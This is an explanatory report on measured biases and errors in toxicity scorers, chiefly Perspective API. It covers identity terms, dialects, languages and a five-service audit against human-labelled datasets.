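Dixon and colleagues' original paper proposed an earlier measure, pinned AUC, which mixes comments about a group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and calculates one AUC for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw team described a different flaw in this measure, which it had invented. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of the three measures above and the AUC for the background alone, and the weights shift when the group's comments are more or less toxic than the rest. On a balanced test set,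 each has a weight of 25%.

Borkan and colleagues showed that pinned AUC can change even when the model doesn't. They deleted half the harmless template sentences containing "gay", and Version 1's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased. The bias showed in BPSN, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that don't, and the deletion cut BPSN's weight in pinned AUC to about 17%. Real comments are rarely balanced, so pinned AUC is unreliable for them.

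It works on balanced templates, and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) used it that way in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The paper proposes that developers publish short performance summaries with their models. Its sample card for Perspective shows low values for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual" in version 1, and much more even values in version 5.

### How far Jigsaw's repair reached

When Fortune covered the complaints in September 2017, Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". The improvement depended on which words the team had added data for.

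Borkan and colleagues checked the repair on 1.8 million real comments. Crowd workers had marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them, including mentions a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Both versions showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. On comments under 100 characters, version 6 did better for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

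The change was much smaller over comments of all lengths. Perhaps the repair didn't carry over to longer comments, since most of the comments Jigsaw had added were short. But longer comments also had less bias to begin with, which could explain the smaller change. Borkan and colleagues consider both explanations, but their data doesn't settle the question.

According to *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Jigsaw then released about two million comments in 2019 for a public competition on unintended bias. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes the scoring, which combined the new AUC measures across nine identity groups so that an entrant couldn't win on overall accuracy alone. Hartmann and colleagues note that commercial providers rarely publish a failure like this, let alone run a competition on it.

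The problem came back when Perspective added languages. To test the byte-reading model described earlier, Lees and colleagues had native speakers write templates in 12 languages, which produced about two million sentences. Most BPSN values were above 0.7, but those for Japanese and Korean words meaning "homosexual" were 0.5 or lower, about as bad as version 1 had been in English. Lees and colleagues wrote that the model needed further work.

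### HateCheck: changing more than the group

Identity terms are only one way to mislead a scorer. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering called functional testing, which uses a separate set of cases to check each thing a program should do. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

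Five trained annotators labelled every case. The team removed any case where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same template, which left 3,728. In December 2020 the team ran these through Perspective and applied a threshold of 0.5 to its "identity attack" score.

| Functional test | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
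| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statements that name a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate directly | Not hateful | 18.4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6% |
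| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly and 48.2% of the harmless ones. The second figure is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary traffic, because the team designed the harmless cases to be confusing. Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so it wasn't simply flagging rude words, but it did badly when a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. A site that removed comments based on these labels would have deleted most of the replies that condemned abuse.

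For three of the five reclaimed slurs tested, Perspective flagged every case (51 in total), but it did much better on the other two. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight newer systems and found that none reliably matched community members' judgments of reclaimed slurs, so this weakness isn't confined to older scorers.

On HateCheck templates that differ only in the group named, Perspective's accuracy was similar for all seven groups, ranging from 79.6% for Muslims to 80.8% for gay people and trans people. One of the two research models tested alongside it scored 34.9% on sentences about women and between 69% and 74% on those about the other groups. Röttger and colleagues found systematic bias by target group in both research models but not in Perspective.

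This is compatible with the earlier results on identity terms. All seven groups are often attacked online, and HateCheck has no matching sentences about groups that are attacked less often, such as tall people or Canadians. A scorer that inflated the scores of all seven groups equally would therefore pass. HateCheck's accuracy figures also combine misses with false alarms, and more than two-thirds of its cases are hateful, so the figures could hide differences in false alarms between groups. The 54% accuracy on sentences like "I love ___" suggests that a group's name still pushed scores up.

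These figures describe a model from 2020, and Jigsaw kept changing Perspective afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues rescored HateCheck and Dixon's templates between May and August 2026 for their archive, so researchers can compare the late scores with the early ones after the service closes. In a 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services still frequently relied on identity terms to predict hate speech.

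### What artificial sentences can't show

The controlled design isolates a cause well, but its sentences are short and odd. A HateCheck case averages about nine words. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the templates for Perspective cover only a small set of very specific comments, and the results on real comments confirm this warning. HateCheck also doesn't test how a scorer handles humour and other cases where people disagree about what is hateful. Röttger and colleagues write that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

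Swapping the identity word should sometimes change the score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but hardly ever the second, so giving both the same score would be a mistake. Deciding which swaps should leave the score unchanged requires knowing how people use the words.

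Results can also depend on how a template is phrased. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded templates slightly without changing their meaning, across four language tasks, and found that the measured bias varied widely and sometimes changed direction. A gap that appears in only one template may be a quirk of that sentence. Some tests are also hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, one of Perspective's weakest areas in English, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

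The hardest problem comes when developers use such a test to guide repairs. Dixon and colleagues chose a list of identity terms, added data for those most skewed towards toxic comments, and then tested the result with a similar list. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models directly on parts of HateCheck and held back other parts. Accuracy rose on individual tests and identity groups that the models hadn't seen, but it fell when a whole class of related tests was held back, and on ordinary hate speech data. A developer who checked only the unseen groups would have concluded that the repair had worked.

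## Comparisons between dialects, communities and languages

A tester can check how a toxicity scorer treats the word "gay" by replacing it with "tall" and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Changing the dialect or language changes most of the wording, so researchers have to compare texts that differ in many ways. A gap between the scores is an error only if the texts are equally toxic.

The scorer in the earlier example wrongly flags 3% of harmless comments and misses 20% of toxic ones. It would flag 6.9% of all comments in a community where 5% are toxic, and 12.2% in one where 12% are toxic. It flags the second community nearly twice as often, although its error rates are the same for both. But the same gap would appear if both communities were 5% toxic and the scorer wrongly flagged 8.7% of the second community's harmless comments. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs evidence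 about toxicity that doesn't come from the scorer.

### African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give two pairs of sentences in which both members of each pair mean the same thing. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless phrasing in African American English, at 0.95. It scored "What's up, bro!" at 0.07 and a similar greeting with a reclaimed slur at 0.90. The pairs come from the linguist Arthur Spears, who described how speakers of the dialect use such words without offence. His description is good evidence that the sentences are equally harmless among those speakers, but two pairs are too few to show how common the problem is.

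To identify tweets in African American English at scale, Sap and colleagues used an existing model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in African American English or in what the study calls White-aligned English. The dialect is only a proxy for race, since many African Americans don't use it in every setting, or at all.

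Sap and colleagues applied the dialect model to two datasets of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. A few words might have produced these correlations by making a tweet look both like the dialect and rude, so the researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn. The correlations held, except that the one with "hateful" in the larger dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing a reclaimed slur.

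Next they trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on held-out tweets.

| Training dataset | Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly predicts "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly predicts "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the crowd workers' label, so the wrongly flagged tweets are ones the workers had not marked as offensive or abusive. If the workers were too harsh on the dialect, the true rates are higher. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. This is presumably because the workers had labeled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, and the classifier usually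 did too.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. On average, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% chance of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In a separate collection, where 4,132 people had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by White users. Using self-reported race avoids any mistakes by the dialect model, but nobody had judged how toxic these tweets were. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. Readers who count all swearing as toxic may reject that assumption, and the wording that Jigsaw gave its raters is closer to their view.

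Sap and colleagues found that the classifiers they trained were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the tweets were in African American English. People sometimes repeat this as a finding about Perspective. For Perspective, which the team queried in December 2018, the study reports only correlations. The correlation between score and African American English was 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled datasets, but 0.06 on a random sample of tweets. The correlation with self-reported African American race was 0.04.

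A correlation of 0.06 means that dialect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in scores. The correlations don't show whether there is a large gap between dialects among the few tweets that score above a site's threshold. The higher figures may partly reflect how researchers collected the datasets. The smaller dataset came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech lexicon, so its tweets in African American English are unlikely to be typical.

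Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found signs of racial bias in all five. Two of the three had helped build the smaller dataset that Sap and colleagues examined, so they were partly critiquing their own work.

Jigsaw has replaced the model that Sap and colleagues queried, and later studies have not repeated their test exactly. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compares Perspective with two versions of Detoxify on utterances that contain African American English expressions, and illustrates the bias against the dialect with three pairs of sentences that should get similar scores. *How AI Fails* (2025) offers an interactive tool for teaching people about this bias. A developer who filters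 training data with a scorer that has the bias also removes more text in the dialect.

### What labellers know about the speaker

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labellers would judge the same tweets differently if they knew more about the speaker. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two labelled datasets and divided crowd workers into three groups, with five workers from each group judging every tweet. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the team inferred from the dialect. Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

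| What workers saw | Offensive to them | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly changed whether the workers themselves took offence.

This design avoids the assumption about equal toxicity, because the tweets are the same in every group. It shows that a label depends partly on what the labeller knows. It doesn't show which label is correct, though, and some workers may have followed hints in the task. The instructions told them that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the examples marked several tweets by Black authors as not toxic. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that about 75% of the workers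 were White and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Even so, the result matters for Perspective because its raters judged comments without any information about the author. A model trained on their labels can't recover that missing information.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Whether a word is harmless can depend on the speaker's community as well as their dialect. Linguists who study queer communities describe "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults as a friendly way of coping with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and compared their accounts with others, including white nationalists'. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of the white nationalists.

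The two groups write about different things in different styles, and the account scores don't show how toxic either group's tweets really were. A tweet can argue for racial segregation in polite language, and drag queens may use rude words in friendly greetings. Perspective could have scored the banter too high, the racism too low, or both.

Dias Oliva and colleagues therefore also examined individual tweets and found cases in which Perspective failed to recognise that conventionally offensive words had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech. This is better evidence of error than the ranking of accounts, though it depends on the researchers' reading of the tweets. HateCheck gives narrower support, since Perspective also flagged most of the test's reclaimed slur cases, which several annotators had judged not to be hateful.

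In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ people were among the readers more likely to flag comments, so it doesn't follow that a scorer should simply be more lenient with words common in LGBTQ speech. Nobody appears to have repeated the drag queen comparison with a later version of Perspective.

### English outside the United States

Insults also vary between countries that share a language. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from Indian English.

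| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about journalists, using an Indian insult that blends "press" and "prostitute" | 0.18 | The same complaint with the insult spelled out as a phrase | 0.71 |
| A strong Hindi insult, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent, then "let it go!" | 0.97 |

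A site with a threshold of 0.7 would remove the remark about being Tamil and publish the Hindi insult. Both sentences in the last pair are in English apart from the insult, as posts on Indian social media often are, so the pair isn't a comparison between Hindi and English. It shows that Perspective failed to detect a common insult in English text, but it is little evidence of how Perspective scored comments written entirely in Hindi.

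Besides choosing these examples to illustrate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues searched for such words systematically. They took 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then replaced the word "person" in 33 template sentences with the nouns and names from these lists and recorded how the scores changed.

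The words fell into four groups. Strong insults raised every score to a high level. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores mostly in sentences that had started with mid-range scores. The other two groups, which included several local slurs, raised scores weakly or hardly at all.

To find out which of these reactions were mistakes, Ghosh and colleagues asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than the words that hardly changed the score, which supports treating Perspective's reaction as a bias. They also found the weakly scored slurs offensive. But Nigerian raters found the first group somewhat more offensive than those slurs, so an outsider's guess about which scores were wrong would have been less reliable there. The raters judged single words without the context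 that can make a word harmless or insulting, but their ratings are still evidence independent of Perspective.

### German

Perspective also scored German text as too toxic, according to Nogara and colleagues. They first used a random sample of 2.67 million tweets from 11 European countries, scored in September 2022. Between September and December 2023, they scored another 1.22 million German and 1.45 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines.

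| Comparison | Median score, German | Median score, other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, against other countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets in German, against Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Vaccine tweets in German, against their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The first two rows don't rule out the possibility that German speakers were ruder, but ruder users wouldn't explain the distribution of the German scores. A few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of them, whereas scores in other languages formed a smooth curve.

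Nogara and colleagues looked for a cause of the spikes in the German scores but didn't find one. Letters such as ä and ü don't seem to explain them, because German tweets had the spikes with or without these letters, and tweets in Swedish, which also uses ä, had no such spikes. The tweets with the odd scores used some common words slightly more often, including "die", the German for "the", but the spikes remained after the team set aside tweets with those words.

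To separate the effect of language from that of content, the researchers translated tweets into English with the open-source program Argos Translate and scored both versions. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the original scored a median of 0.085 higher than its translation. Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, a news article from a University of Southern California institute that took part in the study, reports this as "8.5% higher". But 0.085 is an absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1, not a relative increase, and most of the English versions scored close to 0.

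A translation program might soften insults, which would lower the English scores even if the scorer had no bias against German. As a control, the team translated Italian tweets into English and found a median difference of about zero. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and reported similar results, without giving the figures. The second control is better because it compares two machine translations of the same tweet.

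Perspective scored Wikipedia summaries of 12,279 pages that exist in both German and English as more toxic in German, though encyclopedia summaries are seldom insulting in either language. Random summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese didn't show the German pattern of spikes. Together, these results are strong evidence that Perspective gave ordinary German text inflated scores.

The evidence is weaker for the few tweets that a site might remove. Nogara and colleagues imagined a site that deletes every tweet above a threshold, and compared the number of deletions for the German originals and the English translations. The median increase across thresholds was about 430% for tweets and 410% for users, who were scored by the average of their tweets. They describe this as four times more tweets and users, although an increase of 430% makes 5.3 times as many. At a threshold of 0.7, which they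 took from Jigsaw's guidance, they report a tenfold difference. Lee's article wrongly gives the fourfold figure for the default threshold.

These multiples depend on high-scoring tweets, where softened translations would distort the results most. The Italian control can't rule out such softening, because most tweets contain no insult to soften and the median difference would be near zero even if the program toned down every swear word. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites earlier research in which translating Brazilian Portuguese into English lowered toxicity scores, especially for highly toxic comments, so it scores posts in the original Portuguese. Translation could have lowered the German tweets' scores too.

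Nogara and colleagues also found that the gap between the scores of a German tweet and its English translation grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9, and took this to mean that the bias was worse for more toxic tweets. The correlation is less informative than it looks because, when nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the German score minus the English score nearly equals the German score. The two will then correlate strongly whatever the cause.

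The study has no human judgments of toxicity, which would help to show how much of the fourfold figure is bias. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) uses about 3,600 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, but they were hand-labelled for antisemitism rather than toxicity. Nogara and colleagues cite its finding that well-known antisemitic codes could substantially lower a message's score. A German site using these scores could therefore have removed too many harmless posts while missing coded antisemitism.

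Neither the study nor Lee's article includes a reply from Jigsaw. The study appeared at a conference in June 2025, when its newest scores were about 18 months old. Nobody appears to have repeated the translation test since, and it will be impossible to repeat once the service closes.

*Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) lists the German bias among the limits on its comparisons between countries. Its team checked Perspective against their own labels on 500 English posts, so the check can't show whether scores in different languages are comparable.

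### Portuguese, and whether to translate

A scorer can also perform poorly in a language without consistently scoring it too high. *A Change in Perspective* (Buzelin, Aquino et al., 2024) tested Perspective on hand-labelled Portuguese and English tweets in June 2024. Its AUC was 0.743 in Portuguese and 0.942 in English. With the best threshold for each language, 48% of its Portuguese flags were correct, compared with 81% of its English flags.

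Human labels make this a better test of accuracy than a comparison of average scores, but the two sets of tweets may not be equally hard. One of the Portuguese tweets that Perspective misjudged claimed that there were countless terrorists among refugees, which is hateful without being rude. The English tweets came from the 25,000-tweet dataset that Sap and colleagues examined, where most of the toxic tweets are offensive rather than hateful. Labels in that dataset also tend to be biased against African American English. A scorer with the same bias would match those labels more often and appear more accurate.

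Buzelin and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. In Portuguese, 100 labelled tweets were enough to beat Perspective's AUC. In English, their classifier had far more training data but reached an AUC of only 0.934. Both classifiers had the advantage of training on data from the dataset they were tested on, but only the Portuguese one outperformed Perspective, so Perspective's weakness in Portuguese is probably real. AUCs were also lower outside English in Jigsaw's own tests, as Buzelin and colleagues report them, at 0.98 in English, 0.91 in Russian and 0.87 across ten other languages.

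If a scorer works best in English, translating everything first may help, even though translation softens insults. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this with an open classifier instead of Perspective. Translating first did better than ready-made classifiers in 12 of 16 languages. A site would still need to test its own languages, since translation did no better in the other four.

Another option is to correct the scores for each language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on machine translation for 1,600 languages, uses a newer toxicity classifier that also has biases between languages. Its team scores professionally written harmless sentences in each language to find a baseline, then subtracts that baseline from later scores. The subtraction uses log-odds, which convert a score s to ln[s / (1 − s)].

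The two medians for ordinary tweets in the German study can serve as rough baselines. On the log-odds scale, the German median of 0.075 becomes −2.51 and the other median, 0.023, becomes −3.75, so German scores are 1.24 too high. A German tweet that scored 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting 1.24 gives −0.39, or a score of 0.40. A shift that looks trivial near zero can therefore decide whether a site removes a tweet. However, the correction assumes that the bias is the same size on the log-odds scale for mild and severe texts, and it would not remove the unexplained spikes in the German scores.

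## Tests against human labels on commercial services and a live chat

A site that leaves Perspective can switch to another company's scorer, so it matters whether those scorers make the same mistakes. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues ran the same texts through five services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, and the text moderation feature of Google's Natural Language API. The texts already had labels, so the team could count misses and wrong flags directly, which wasn't possible in many of the dialect and language comparisons.

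### Five services and four datasets

The team sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four existing English datasets:

- Civil Comments: 50,000 online comments, about 48 words long on average, which Jigsaw published.
- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts, in which most of the hate is explicit.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC): 33,000 social media posts, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it.
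- ToxiGen: 7,800 sentences about minority groups, which the language model GPT-3 wrote and human reviewers then labelled. Most of the hateful ones are implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or open threats.

Civil Comments has labels for toxicity, while the other three datasets mainly concern hate and offence against groups. Hartmann and colleagues explain in their later review that toxicity covers rude language in general, whereas hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion.

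Each service returns several scores under its own category names. For each dataset, the team chose the categories closest to the labels and took the highest score among them. Taking the highest score makes a flag more likely, so a site that uses only Perspective's toxicity score would probably have fewer wrong flags and more misses than there were in the audit.

Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful or toxic texts that the service missed, followed by the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

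| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% |
| Amazon | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% |
| Google | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% |

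Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, though it almost never flagged a harmless one. On Civil Comments it missed only about a fifth of the toxic comments and still wrongly flagged few harmless ones. An operator who had seen only the Civil Comments results would not have known how poorly Perspective detects implicit hate.

Perspective missed implicit hate in ToxiGen partly because of the threshold. Its AUC there was 0.829, second only to OpenAI's 0.872, so it usually scored implicit hate higher than harmless text, but too low to trigger a flag. A lower threshold would catch more implicit hate but would also wrongly flag more posts like those in HateXplain, where Perspective already flagged 42% of the harmless ones.

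One figure in the table doesn't add up. On a balanced dataset, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. For OpenAI on ToxiGen that gives

100 − (33.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 80.6%,

but the audit lists an accuracy of 70.3%. The other four services' ToxiGen figures agree with the formula to within about a tenth of a percentage point. If OpenAI's accuracy and its rate of wrong flags are both right, it must have missed about 54% of the hateful sentences, not 33%. The F1 score in the same row, a separate summary of the errors, also fits a miss rate of about 54%. OpenAI would then have missed slightly more implicit hate than Amazon did, instead of far less.

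The same check shows a smaller problem with the HateXplain results. The accuracies listed for all five services are consistent with their error rates only if about 59% of the posts were hateful, although the paper describes every dataset as balanced.

### Why Civil Comments may flatter Perspective

Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 in its documentation, measured on its own held-out test data. Hartmann and colleagues got a similar result, 0.972, on Civil Comments, the only one of their four datasets that came from Jigsaw. On the other three, they got 0.70 to 0.83.

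One possible reason is that Jigsaw trained Perspective on some of these comments or very similar ones. Nobody outside the company can check, because it hasn't published the full training set. Hartmann and colleagues raise the general problem of test data leaking into training, but they don't show that it happened here.

Perspective would have an advantage on Civil Comments even without any leak, because that dataset has the kind of toxicity labels its models learn to predict. Some of its "errors" on the other datasets may be correct by the definition of toxicity it was trained on, and count as errors only because those datasets label something different.

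Civil Comments may also be an easy dataset. Its texts are more than twice as long as those in the other datasets, which gives a scorer more words to work with, and the team kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. Amazon's service did even better than Perspective overall, with an AUC of 0.974. This result could mean that the dataset is easy for any good scorer, or that Amazon had also trained on it, which was possible because Jigsaw had made it public.

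### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues also compared eight groups using pinned AUC. Jigsaw's researchers criticised this measure for shifting when one group's texts are more toxic than the rest, but the criticism matters less here because Hartmann's team balanced the texts for each group.

Perspective's results for a group depended heavily on the dataset. On ToxiGen, its pinned AUC ranged from 0.90 for women to 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 0.72 for Latinx people. On Civil Comments, the figure for Latinx people was 0.98, the highest of all, although the dataset had only 130 comments about them. An operator can't assume that a scorer will do worst on the same group in every dataset.

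Google's service produced the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its false positive rates on ToxiGen reached 99% for Jewish and disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Google may have chosen to flag too much rather than too little because it expected human moderators to review the flags. But if the service flags nearly every sentence about Jewish people, moderators learn almost nothing from the flags, and those who trust the service too much may remove harmless sentences.

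### Swapping 34 pairs of words

A group's error rate can be high because its texts are harder to judge or more often mislabeled. To isolate the effect of the group's name, Hartmann and colleagues ran substitution tests on all five services, similar to those researchers had run on Perspective.

They drew up 34 pairs of words, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight", "Muslim" with "Christian" and "woman" with "man". They swapped the words in 25,738 pairs of sentences based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and in 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. For each pair, they subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's, so a negative result means the marginalised version scored higher.

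Words for LGBTQIA+ people gave higher scores than their counterparts on all five services and in both sets of sentences. The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. At the average for "gay", a harmless sentence that scored 0.40 with "straight" would score 0.64 with "gay" and cross a threshold of 0.5.

Other gaps were smaller or confined to one service. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against words for Muslims and Jews, but that gap disappeared in hateful sentences. Gaps were generally smaller in those sentences because a score already close to 1 has little room to rise. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. Words for Latinx people usually scored lower than the matching words for white people. There were too few sentences about disabled people to draw any conclusion.

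The dominant group's name can also raise the score, so a small gap between groups doesn't show that a group's name has no effect. For example, averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, while "Being Male is fun" scored only 0.18. The first two scores show no bias against Black people relative to white people, but "Black" and "White" may both have raised the score.

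Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to its scores, which puzzled Hartmann and colleagues. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the wrong flags, but "Islam" was one of the 34 words they swapped. The service may react to religion in general. "Christians" was among the five words that contributed most to its wrong flags on HateXplain, so a sentence could keep its high score after the swap.

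### Which words caused the errors

In the third experiment, the team used a method called SHAP to work out how much each word contributed to a score. The method hides some of the words behind a mask, queries the service again and records how the score changes. A word's effect can depend on which other words are visible, so SHAP averages over the possible combinations. For a text of n words, the contribution of word i is

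φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score when only those words are visible.

In an invented example, the text "gay wedding" scores 0.05 with both words hidden, 0.45 with only "gay" visible, 0.05 with only "wedding" visible, and 0.35 with both visible. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 if it is revealed first and 0.30 if second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. Revealing "wedding" adds nothing if it is revealed first and lowers the score by 0.10 if second, so its contribution is −0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

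A 20-word text has more than a million combinations of words, so the software estimates the average from a sample. Even with sampling, the team could analyse only the wrong decisions on ToxiGen and HateXplain, which took over a million queries. Perspective and Microsoft's service each needed two weeks of continuous requests.

Group names often contributed to wrong flags. "Gay" was the strongest contributor for Perspective on HateXplain, and 26 of the top 50 words for Google were identity terms. Perspective's list for ToxiGen included "queer" and "black" but also "are". The last is probably noise, because a 1.2% rate of wrong flags leaves fewer than 50 sentences to analyse. The words that contributed most to missed hate were often pleasant ones, such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest". Because the team analysed only errors, these lists don't show how often a given word leads to an error.

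Two members of the team then read a random 5% of the errors (928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses) and assigned each a likely cause. They agreed moderately well on the texts that both coded, with a kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This excludes texts that either marked "unsure". The table gives the most informative categories.

| Cause that the coders assigned | Perspective | The other four services |
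|---|---|---|
| *Share of wrong flags* | | |
| A slur in a text that wasn't hateful | 23% | 5–16% |
| A description of a hateful topic | 16% | 9–35% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6–9% |
| A neutral mention of a group | 6% | 15–27% |
| None: the text was hateful after all | 13% | 2–10% |
| *Share of misses* | | |
| Implicit hate | 24% | 19–28% |
| Hate that resembled a neutral description | 20% | 15–22% |
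| An unfamiliar name for the group | 8% | 8–15% |
| None: the text wasn't hateful after all | 11% | 7–12% |

Neutral mentions of a group caused a much smaller share of wrong flags for Perspective than for the other services. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may have helped, although "gay" still topped the list for HateXplain. Perspective made so few wrong flags on ToxiGen that almost all of those in its column must come from HateXplain, while the other services' columns have a somewhat different mix of the two datasets.

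### How often scorers flag counter-speech

About 9% of Perspective's wrong flags were on counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hate, often while quoting it. That share depends partly on how much counter-speech the datasets contain, so it doesn't show how likely Perspective is to flag a given piece. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured that likelihood directly in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* by scoring both hateful statements and the replies experts had written to counter them.

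| Perspective attribute | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |

The margins of error are mostly between 7 and 10 percentage points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. Perspective's insult score flagged almost none of the replies but missed most of the hate, so switching to it would replace wrongly flagged replies with missed hate.

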